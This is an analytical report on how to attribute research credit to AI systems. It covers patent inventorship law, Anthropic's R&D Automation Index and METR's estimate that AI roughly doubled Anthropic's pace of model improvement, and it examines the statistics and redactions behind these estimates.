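In late 1984 scientists at Burroughs Wellcome, a drug company, found that AZT worked against two mouse viruses of the same general type as HIV. They had no test for HIV in human cells, so they sent the compound, under a code name, to Samuel Broder and Hiroaki Mitsuya at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), who had developed one. By 6 February 1985 the company had drafted a patent application that described using AZT to treat AIDS. About two weeks later the NIH reported that the compound was active against HIV.

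Barr, which wanted to sell a generic version, argued that Broder and Mitsuya were joint inventors because Burroughs Wellcome had only a hope that AZT would work until they tested it. The court disagreed on five of the six patents, holding that an inventor can conceive an invention without knowing that it will work. The draft application described the idea in enough detail that only ordinary testing remained, and it corroborated the date of conception. The NIH scientists had helped to reduce the invention to practice.

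The sixth patent covered the use of AZT to raise patients' counts of certain immune cells. The draft did not show that the company had thought of this before the NIH's clinical work, so the court sent that question back for more evidence. Different claims from the same collaboration could therefore have different inventors, which is a good reason not to record a single originator for a whole project.

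The decision is much less satisfactory as an account of whose work mattered. Without a test on HIV, Burroughs Wellcome would have had a plausible idea but no good reason to give AZT to patients. Broder and Mitsuya's contribution may have made an enormous difference, but it earned them no share of five patents. The legal test of conception isn't designed to measure that difference, so it is the wrong test for judging the importance of AI in research.

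### The Patent Office's guidance of November 2025

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that only a human being can be an inventor under American patent law. It did not decide how to treat inventions that a person makes with an AI system's help. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office told its examiners to judge the human user by a test for joint inventors, which requires each person to have made a significant contribution.

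The Office withdrew that guidance in November 2025. Its replacement treats AI systems as tools, comparable to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. The test for joint inventors now applies only among people. If one person worked with an AI system, examiners should ask whether that person conceived the invention in the traditional sense. They should reject an application that names an AI system as an inventor.

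This is simpler, but the hard case remains. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system for a better way to limit training updates, and it replies with a complete, working formula. She had only stated a goal, so she hadn't conceived the formula when she asked, but she understood it completely once she had read the answer. If a human colleague had sent her the same formula, he would be the inventor. If the AI system is treated as an instrument like a microscope, she could be said to have conceived the invention when she recognised what it showed her, although a microscope doesn't explain what it shows or propose a use for it. The guidance gives no clear answer, and it doesn't bind the courts.

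The Office normally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. Examiners rarely see a chat transcript, and the guidance adds no special duty to keep one. Inventorship is most likely to become an issue years later, when a competitor challenges a valuable patent. If the company has kept its prompts, they may help it show what its staff contributed, or they may be strong evidence that the staff contributed very little.

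### What counts as enough

| | Sufficient evidence of origin | What would defeat the claim | Can an AI system be the originator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement | Transcripts of the recognition, and a literature search that found no earlier description | An earlier description, or proof that people or training supplied the idea | Yes |
| Erdős register | A checked solution, and no earlier one found so far | An earlier solution, even if the AI system never saw it | Yes |
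| US patent law | A corroborated, definite idea in a person's mind | Evidence that the idea came from someone else | No |

Mestre's drafts would count differently under these standards. A register like the mathematicians' depends on work that others can read, so Claude's entry would probably stand until he made the drafts public, and would then change whether or not Claude had learned from them. Under patent law, private drafts can corroborate conception. Anthropic could not patent the natural DNA sequence on its own, but if it patented a gene-editing tool based on ART, Mestre could prove that it had taken the invention from him only by showing that he had conceived that tool and had communicated the idea to the people named as its inventors. His drafts apparently describe a natural system, which may be far from a definite idea for a tool. He would also have to persuade a court that typing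 something into a company's chat system amounts to telling its scientists, which Anthropic denies in its statement about access.

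## Anthropic's R&amp;D Automation Index: reconstructing AI's role from work records

A company that wants to know how much of last month's research AI systems carried out has to examine thousands of small tasks, and for most of them nobody recorded who did what. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate, called the R&D Automation Index, that it had reconstructed from its staff's messages and documents. Unlike the share of code written by AI, the index also covers work that produces no code.

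### Epoch AI's task list and scale

Anthropic graded AI's part in each task on a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, published the scale in June with a first attempt at a full list of AI R&D tasks.

Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research usually extrapolate something easier to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. But tests of task length leave out much of a researcher's job, such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for success. Economists track automation in other occupations with O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks, but it is too coarse for tracking the automation of AI research. The first task it lists for computer and information research scientists is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving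 computer hardware and software", which describes nearly everything an AI engineer does.

Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The "run" category, for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping deployed models reliable. When the agent in the earlier story restarted a crashed run overnight, it was doing a "run" task. Choosing the cap rather than any of forty other ideas would belong under "decide". Epoch AI split a task wherever AI systems might automate its parts at very different times. It made especially fine divisions in tasks that depend on judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training method.

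It then rated how far current AI systems automate each task, on a scale from AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Label | AI's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | None | Does everything |
| AL1 | Marginal | Occasionally looks things up, brainstorms or polishes text | Works much as before |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
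| AL3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and puts the pieces together |
| AL4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| AL5 | Autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Has little or no part |

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether her cap on training updates is still useful. At AL3 she asks an agent to write code for a comparison, checks the code, and tells the agent which learning rates to try. When the runs finish, she asks for charts, decides what they mean and writes the conclusion. At AL4 she types "find out whether we still need the cap, using at most 40 runs". The agent plans the comparison, launches it, fixes what breaks and drafts a conclusion. She has it repeat one doubtful run and approves the report.

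Real work often falls between AL3 and AL4. In the ablation described earlier, the agent planned 240 runs and the researcher cut them to 40. The cut could count as making the decisions, which would put the task at AL3, or as correcting the agent's course, which would allow AL4. Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective and hopes that people will develop better ways to make them.

### From Slack messages to a percentage

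Anthropic's post of September 2026 on measuring the pace of AI development describes how it built the index:

1. For each week of July, it sampled 20% of the relevant staff.
2. A Claude agent read Slack (a workplace chat program) and internal documents to work out what these people had been doing. This produced about 15,000 tasks.
3. Anthropic grouped the tasks into 542 "nodes", or kinds of work, with an average of about 28 tasks each.
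4. It froze this set of nodes as a basket, so that the index follows the same kinds of work from month to month.
5. A second Claude acted as judge and rated AI's part in the work on Epoch AI's scale.

The frozen basket works like the basket of goods behind an inflation rate. If AI systems led all the monitoring of training runs and nothing else, and monitoring grew from 10% of the staff's tasks to 30%, an index based on each month's own tasks would triple, even though the AI systems could do nothing new. Freezing the basket prevents this, but the basket goes out of date. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the share of interactive AI sessions at Anthropic spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Those figures seem to cover the whole company, not only research, but a basket from the autumn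 would probably still have given such work too little weight by spring. The July basket will age in the same way. It has the opposite problem when Anthropic applies it to earlier months, because it may include kinds of work that were still rare then.

Like a contribution ledger, the second step misses thought and conversation that nobody recorded. The sampling also starts from people, so a job that an agent completed without anyone mentioning it might not appear in any sampled employee's records. That makes the method poorly suited to finding work at AL5, the level at which people take no part. Epoch AI similarly warns that a list based on how people do research would miss progress that AI systems make in quite different ways.

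### The rise to 26%

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the same results. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) notes that the published series goes back to August 2025.

The zero result at AL5 depends partly on a strict definition. Epoch AI's top level allows "little or no human involvement". As Mint describes Anthropic's version, an AL5 system must identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a human. An agent that fixed a bug after someone had reported it might meet Epoch AI's definition but not Anthropic's.

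The increase from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how abruptly AI's role changed, because the figure counts only work that has crossed a boundary. If AI's part in each task followed a bell curve on a continuous scale, with AL3 starting at 2.5 and AL4 at 3.5, the August results would fit an average of about 3.2. With the same spread, a February share of just under 1% would fit an average of about 2.3. On these assumptions, the typical task moved up by slightly less than one level in six months, which is a large change and describes the shift better than "26 times as much". This change in level doesn't measure how much faster research went, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses.

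The percentage also depends on how much each node counts. If all 542 counted equally, 26% would be about 141 nodes. But if those 141 were routine nodes with 50 tasks each, they would contain about 7,050 of the 15,000 tasks, and weighting by task would give 47% from the same ratings. Neither method measures importance, since a decision to abandon a whole line of research could be a single task.

### What the agreement figures show

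Anthropic checked the model's ratings against ratings by its employees. The model and an employee gave the same level 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Pairs of employees gave the same level only 35% of the time.

The 35% is the most informative of these figures because it shows that two Anthropic employees usually gave different answers about AI's part in the work, even though they know the work, the tools and one another. So for any single task, a rating of AL3 or AL4 is closer to an opinion than a measurement.

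Employees might disagree because they know different facts. One may remember a conversation in which a colleague talked the agent out of a bad plan, while the other has seen only the finished report. Better logs would reduce this kind of disagreement. Employees might also know the same facts but interpret the scale differently, as with the cut from 240 runs to 40, and more worked examples would help with that. To distinguish the two causes, Anthropic could give pairs of employees the same complete record of a task. If their ratings still matched only about 35% of the time, the main problem would be the scale.

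The 97% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the index puts about 65% of the work at AL3, 26% at AL4 and up to 10% lower. Someone who ignored the records and rated every task AL3 would be within one level of every rating from AL2 to AL4. If all the lower ratings were AL2, even two people choosing levels at random in those proportions would be within one level of each other about 95% of the time and would match exactly about half the time. Anthropic's employees matched exactly less often than that, so they must have spread their ratings more widely than the index does or rated a more varied sample of work. The model probably did better than chance, but the 97% doesn't show by how much.

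A tolerance of one level is also too loose for the headline result, because "collaborates" and "leads" are only one level apart. Suppose the true shares were 70% at AL3 and 20% at AL4, and the judge rated one in ten of the AL3 tasks one level too high and one in twenty of the AL4 tasks one level too low. It would report 26% at AL4 (20 + 7 − 1), which is nearly a third too high, even though every rating was within one level of the truth.

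The model agreed with employees more often than they agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that it was the best judge. The numbers do fit a case where the model always chose the right level and each employee did so 59% of the time. The model would then match an employee 59% of the time, and two employees would match about 35% of the time (0.59 × 0.59). But the percentages would be the same if the model always chose a level that was one too high and each employee made that mistake 59% of the time. (Both calculations ignore cases where two employees agree on some other level.) Agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations because they only compare opinions with each other, and the employees' opinions aren't a reliable standard. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic report, cites research on how difficult it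 is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. Participants in the chatbot experiment by Zindulka and colleagues also misattributed many ideas after only a week.

Checking the accuracy of labels requires comparing them with something other than opinion. In a separate study of sessions with its coding agent, Anthropic had a model read each transcript and classify the type of work, then compared the labels with data that the software records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did show code changes. This is much stronger evidence than a second opinion, though it doesn't show how many code-changing sessions the model labelled as something else. But no automatic record shows who led a task. Someone could confirm from the logs that an agent launched forty runs, but would still have to decide whether the researcher was directing it closely or merely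 supervising.

The best available test would be to observe a few hundred tasks as they happened, with screen recordings and short notes from the people involved, and have several trained raters agree on a level for each. Anthropic could then check how often the judge reached the same level from Slack and documents alone. The raters' level would still involve judgement, but the test would show how much information about the work the records leave out.

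The direction of the trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, and a judge that overstated Claude's role equally in every month would have inflated the February figure too. But a change in the records could still exaggerate the rise. If staff seldom mentioned Claude in Slack in February, but agents were posting long reports there by August, the judge would have had less evidence of Claude's work in February. This is unlikely to explain most of the increase from under 1% to 26%, but it could explain some of it.

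### Claude as judge of Claude's work

Claude both compiled the list of tasks and rated them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model might overrate work that resembles its own, or it might equally understate its own contribution if its training has taught it to present itself as an assistant.

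Errors that the two Claudes share are harder to detect than favouritism. If Claude tends to overlook informal advice between colleagues, the first Claude will leave it off the list and the second won't rate it. Comparing the judge's ratings with employees' ratings can't reveal the omission, because the employees would be rating tasks from the same list. A better check would be to ask some of the sampled employees to list the week's tasks themselves before seeing Claude's list.

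The records themselves may also favour AI systems, because agents write out their reasons, as in PROV-AGENT's logs, and people often don't. Replacing Claude with a human judge wouldn't solve this problem, because a person with only the same messages could easily overrate the agent's part too.

Two easy tests would help. Anthropic could have another company's model rate the same records, which would expose biases peculiar to Claude but not those common to most language models. It could also swap Claude's name with the person's in a sample of records. A fair judge should then reverse its account of who led the task. A new version of the judge might apply the scale differently, so Anthropic would need to rate at least one old month with both versions, as statisticians do when they change the method behind an economic series.

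Campbell reports that Anthropic wants other developers to be able to reproduce the index and third parties to validate it. Outside validators would need to read a sample of the original messages, because with only the list of nodes and the ratings they could check the arithmetic but not whether Claude had led anything. The messages contain commercial secrets and private remarks, so validators would probably have to read them on Anthropic's premises under strict conditions.

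### OpenAI's count of tokens

Eleven days before Anthropic published its index, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used a different part of Epoch AI's work. It sorts the output of the company's coding agents into Epoch AI's six categories and measures that output in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

In January 2026, the agents' output was mostly research and infrastructure code. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small share. OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

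The small share for planning fits that statement but is weak evidence for it, because decisions take very few words. If an agent writes 200,000 tokens of code and analysis for an experiment and then 200 tokens recommending which result to pursue, planning is 0.1% of its output. The share would be the same whether the researcher followed the recommendation without thinking or ignored it. Counting sessions would give planning more weight, because a short session counts as much as a long one. In its study of coding sessions, Anthropic classed 14% as planning or exploring, although the users and categories were different.

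Token counts also measure only the AI's work. Anthropic's index estimates AI's role relative to a person's, while OpenAI's chart shows how agents divided their own output. If agents produced ten times as many monitoring tokens as in January, they might have taken over monitoring from people, or they might be checking things nobody used to check while people do as much monitoring as before.

OpenAI's figures on whether agents succeed come closer to measuring AI's role. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of tasks that researchers had given to agents, leaving out those with uncertain outcomes, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a human intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group.

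This does not show how many tasks failed. If agents succeeded at 60 of 100 such tasks and people intervened in 33 of the 60, only 27 of the 100 succeeded without help. Interventions also all count the same, whether a researcher reminds an agent where a file is or supplies the idea that rescues the experiment.

A person can also intervene without leading. The human at AL4 supervises and corrects course, so many of OpenAI's tasks with interventions might still qualify for that level. The figures "26% led" and "over half with an intervention" therefore don't show that either company is ahead. They would be easier to compare if both companies published an automation level for each of Epoch AI's categories, based on a shared set of examples. Toner and colleagues found that outside knowledge of automated AI R&D depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. These two reports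 are more detailed than most such releases but not much easier to combine.

One of OpenAI's simpler measures tracks how often researchers ask other teams for technical help, which doesn't require working out who did what. Researchers now post less often in a main internal channel for these requests, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. More reliable software might explain part of the decline, but unlike a token count, the measure shows that people rely less on help they used to need, which is at least a clue to what AI systems have replaced.

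### Leading a task and originating the idea

An AI system can lead a task without contributing any idea, and it can contribute the decisive idea to a task in which it hardly took part. The researcher's work on the cap includes both. The levels here are only plausible ratings:

| Task | Plausible level | Who originated the main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the cap is still useful | AL0 | The laboratory's staff |
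| Plan the ablation | AL3 or AL4 | The agent, though the researcher cut the plan to 40 runs |
| Launch and repair the runs | AL4 | Nobody, as the task needs no new idea |
| Choose the surprising result to pursue | AL0 | The researcher |
| Explain the result | AL1 or AL2 | The researcher, while refuting the AI system's wrong answer |

If each task counted equally, AI would lead one or two of the five, which is 20% or 40%. The percentage would be the same if the AI system had suggested the correct explanation in one sentence and the researcher had done all the testing. Epoch AI's scale puts occasional brainstorming at AL1, the "marginal" level, because it measures how much of the work AI does and how the work changes. This is reasonable for tracking automation, but an idea from a brainstorming session could matter more than all forty runs, and it would not appear in Anthropic's 26%.

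The definition of AL4 also starts from a "high-level ask", so somebody has already chosen the goal. That choice is an important part of research. Anthropic calls the ability to decide which problems are worth solving "research taste", and large gaps in it remain between Claude and people, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. A task list can include choosing a goal as a separate task, as Epoch AI's does in its "decide" category, but dozens of other tasks may depend on that one choice. If a person chose a bad goal and Claude then led fifty tasks in pursuit of it, the index would record a great deal of AI-led research.

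The idea behind a researcher's request may have come from an AI system. Suppose an agent mentions at the end of a report that the cap might be unnecessary at low learning rates, and the researcher replies "please test that". A judge who started reading at her message would conclude that she set the direction and the agent carried it out. The judge would have to read the previous report to see that the agent had proposed the test. Anthropic could add a second rating to its index for who proposed each task, alongside the one for who did most of it. Two employees seldom agree on the level, so Anthropic should expect them to disagree at least as often about who proposed the task.

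## METR's assessment of Anthropic: from who did the work to what difference it made

Even if Anthropic knew who had proposed and led every task, it wouldn't know how much slower its research would have been without AI. In autumn 2026 METR tried to estimate this from the company's internal data. In its report of 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI. The evidence METR was allowed to describe is mainly benchmark trends, interviews and surveys, not records of who or what originated each improvement.

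### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. The staff held about fifteen interviews, which covered a wide range of topics agreed beforehand but not the most sensitive topics.

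The data they saw went well beyond anything Anthropic has published. METR's summary of it, as quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- historical figures for algorithmic efficiency and training compute
- headcount, and "attribution of progress to specific staff"
- lines of code, pull requests and spending on AI agents
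- surveys in which each team estimated how much AI helped it
- internal documents on research contributions that AI systems made autonomously

Attributing progress to specific staff produces a kind of provenance record, since it links improvements to people. The summary mentions no equivalent record for AI systems. The documents on autonomous contributions come closest, but they would leave out everything that people and AI systems did together.

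Anthropic shared much more than METR had expected but withheld a few items as too sensitive, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In return for this access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version of METR's report. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, which they did. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

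### A steeper line on the benchmark chart

The main published evidence is a chart of how Anthropic's models score on AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Much of the evidence for this comes from models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. The published documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

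Shapes other than a steeper line also fit the points. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The points fitted quite well with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Such a jump might come from a single decision to build a bigger model and would not recur every year. dprkay also suspected that two of the unreleased models were earlier or later versions of public ones. If so, the chart contains fewer independent results than it has points.

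METR's other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The estimated acceleration depends on the baseline as much as on the recent scores. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more normal rate were 20 points a year, the same recent progress would be an acceleration by a factor of only 1.45.

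After weighing all its evidence, including the redacted part, METR estimated "around twice" the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks whose results are easy to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks of such tasks badly overstate what AI systems can do in real work. He relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not released anything as detailed. His objection affects how much a doubling on AECI matters for real work more than whether the doubling happened.

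### How METR arrived at 80%

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. The figure is an expert estimate, not a sum of improvements made by AI systems.

METR argues partly by elimination. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so compute growth can't explain the change. As 80,000 Hours describes the reasoning, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

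When other explanations are ruled out one by one, any cause that nobody thought of is wrongly credited to AI. METR therefore also needed direct evidence that AI was speeding up the work, which it took from interviews and surveys. Staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

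METR had its own reasons to be cautious about such answers. METR (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. The tools were from early 2025 and current ones are far better, but it is less clear that people have become better at judging their own speed.

In interviews, staff also told METR that AI was accelerating R&D mainly by assisting researchers, not through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. If agents had made the improvements alone, a laboratory could list them and measure each one. But assisted work has mixed authorship almost by definition, so most of the acceleration METR found comes from the work whose provenance records are hardest to interpret.

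### What the redactions hide

Readers can compare the estimate of 1.9 with the published chart, as dprkay did, but they can't check most of the reasoning that attributes the speedup to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI was responsible. The analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data are also missing. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and has not seen the full report.

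Even someone who could read the full report might not be able to settle the matter. METR concedes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that members of METR's team also disagreed with each other. An outsider can't tell whether most of the team thought 80% was about right or whether it was a compromise between people who thought 50% and people who thought 95%.

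Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious if the acceleration is dangerous, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead. His statement, quoted in full by ETV Bharat, promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

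That policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration has the same two parts as METR's findings: a doubled rate of progress and a plausible case that automated research caused it. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

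METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

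The confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A company that waits for clear evidence of a doubling before it acts could already be well past that threshold. The test for the cause is easier to meet, because the policy requires only that AI be plausibly responsible, and a rough guess of 80% is enough for that.

### What "80% due to AI" implies about the pace without it

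There are two ordinary ways to calculate 80% of an acceleration, and they give different estimates of how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI.

If the causes *add*, the increase over the old pace is 0.9, and AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72. Without AI the pace would be

1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18 times the old one.

If the causes *multiply*, each one scales the effect of the others, as when better software makes every experiment cheaper and more staff then run more of them. AI's 80% is then a share of the growth factor's logarithm, and the pace without AI would be

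1.9^0.2 ≈ 1.14 times the old one.

METR's wording, that most of the acceleration is due to AI, fits both. At the central estimate the choice hardly matters, but the gap widens if the acceleration is larger:

| Acceleration | Without AI, if causes add | Without AI, if causes multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (low end of the interval) | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| 2.8 (high end) | 1.36 | 1.23 |

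At the central estimate, removing AI would slow Anthropic to about 60% of its current pace (1.18 ÷ 1.9 = 0.62, or 1.14 ÷ 1.9 = 0.60). The remaining progress would come from people and computers, much as it did before. So in either case, 80% is not the share of the research that AI did. It matches the 80% of merged code that Claude writes only by coincidence.

### Why 80% of the code isn't a doubling

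The share of code can be turned into an estimate of speed, but only by adding a fact that the code record doesn't contain, namely how people spend their time. Suppose a team spends 30% of its working hours writing code, and AI now writes 80% of that code and saves all the time it would have taken. The team saves 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of its hours, so the same work takes 76% as long:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time saved) = 1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.3

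Computer scientists call this reasoning Amdahl's law. If the team spent a third of the saved hours checking the AI's code, the net saving would be 16% and the speed-up only about 1.2. Even if AI wrote every line, the speed-up would be 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. To work twice as fast, the team would have to save half of all its hours, including time spent on reading, planning, analysis and meetings.

The formula assumes that the team does the same work as before. In practice, researchers who can write code with little effort also run experiments they would once have skipped, and some of these produce useful results. The value of AI's coding could therefore exceed 1.3. But a count of lines doesn't measure that extra value or the time saved elsewhere.

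Working backwards from METR's estimate shows how much would have to happen outside the code. In Anthropic's example, a doubled pace meant an 81-fold scaleup in one year. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of the usual threefold. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. A similar calculation by Cotra, which allows for uncertainty about how much is due to AI, gives two to three times the normal rate.

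She then assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally. In that simple model, if experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour must increase by the square of the increase in progress, so between four and nine times. Sustaining the faster pace takes even more labour because each improvement is harder to find than the last, and her rough guess is a tenfold speed-up of researchers.

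This is close to the figure of 12 in Anthropic's polls, which Cotra finds surprising. The agreement is only limited evidence, because METR puts little trust in the polls and her result depends heavily on the assumption about compute. If METR is right about the doubling, the gap between 1.3 and 10 means that either AI is helping with far more than writing code or something else has also increased.

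### An idea six weeks early

Suppose an AI system suggests the new cap on training updates, which cuts the cost of training by 2%. The laboratory spends $5 million a week on training, so it saves $100,000 a week. If the team would have thought of the cap six weeks later, the suggestion was worth six weeks of savings, or $600,000. The laboratory may save more than $15 million by using the cap for three years, but it would have saved nearly all of that without the suggestion.

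Estimating the delay requires evidence from outside a contribution ledger, such as what the staff had already written down and whether a competitor published the idea soon afterwards. For the same reason, the Copenhagen group's drafts would help in judging the value of Claude's enzyme discovery.

Bringing ideas forward also doesn't necessarily increase the rate of progress. If AI brought every idea forward by six weeks, the laboratory would reach each result six weeks earlier, but after that initial gain it would advance no faster than before.

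For Anthropic's progress to stay faster than its old trend, its lead over that trend has to keep growing. After a year at 1.9 times the old pace, the company would be 0.9 years, or about 47 weeks, ahead. If AI accounts for 80% of that, it would have brought the company's progress forward by about 37 weeks, and the lead would still be growing every week. A record with many ideas from AI systems could be consistent with either a growing lead or one that has stopped growing, because it wouldn't show how much later those ideas would have come without AI.

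### When the idea and the test are both necessary

Counterfactual values can add up to more than the total improvement. If an improvement required both an AI system's idea and a researcher's test, each has a counterfactual value of 100% of the improvement, and the two add up to 200%.

Game theorists often divide joint results with *Shapley values*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. The method considers every order in which the contributors could have joined, credits each with whatever its arrival adds, and takes the average:

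| Order of joining | Added by the idea | Added by the test |
|---|---|---|
| Idea, then test | 0% | 100% |
| Test, then idea | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The shares now add up to 100%. The method also handles less symmetrical cases, such as when a second researcher could have run the test equally well. The idea is then still indispensable, but neither tester is. Averaged over the six possible orders, the idea gets two-thirds of the credit and each tester gets a sixth. Under simple counterfactual values, the testers would get nothing, which seems wrong because somebody had to run the test.

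This makes Shapley values attractive for sharing credit, but the result depends on who counts as a separate contributor. Suppose a chat system has the idea, a researcher designs the test and a coding agent runs it, and all three are necessary. If the laboratory counts them separately, each gets a third of the credit, so AI gets 67%. If it counts the two AI systems as one contributor, AI gets 50%. A company could raise AI's share by splitting one agent into several.

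Calculating Shapley values also requires the result for every possible combination of contributors. With ten contributors there are 1,024 combinations, including the one where nobody takes part. A provenance record describes only the combination that occurred. Someone has to estimate the results of the others, and the Shapley values depend on those estimates.

A fair division of credit also doesn't predict what would be lost by banning the chat system. In the two-contributor example, the laboratory would lose everything, even though the system gets half the credit.

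### The compute behind the experiments

The same problem affects METR's 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models. But researchers also need R&D compute to test their ideas, and *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this has probably grown. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so a sensible company will buy them more computing power.

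Karthik Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective labour and Anthropic responds by doubling R&D compute. The labour alone would raise the pace by a factor of 1.46 (2^0.55) and the compute alone by 1.37 (2^0.45). Together they double it. Dividing the credit in proportion to the exponents gives AI 55% and compute 45%. If METR's 80% is split this way, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration and compute for 36%, with the original 20% still due to other causes.

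Some of Anthropic's staff described their work in terms that fit this account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". The summary also describes the argument's main weakness, which is that Tadepalli assumes computing power costs the same per unit however much the company buys. If the price rises steeply, Anthropic would have bought less of it, and AI would deserve more of the credit. For AI's share to get back to 80%, the cost of each additional unit would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of the amount bought.

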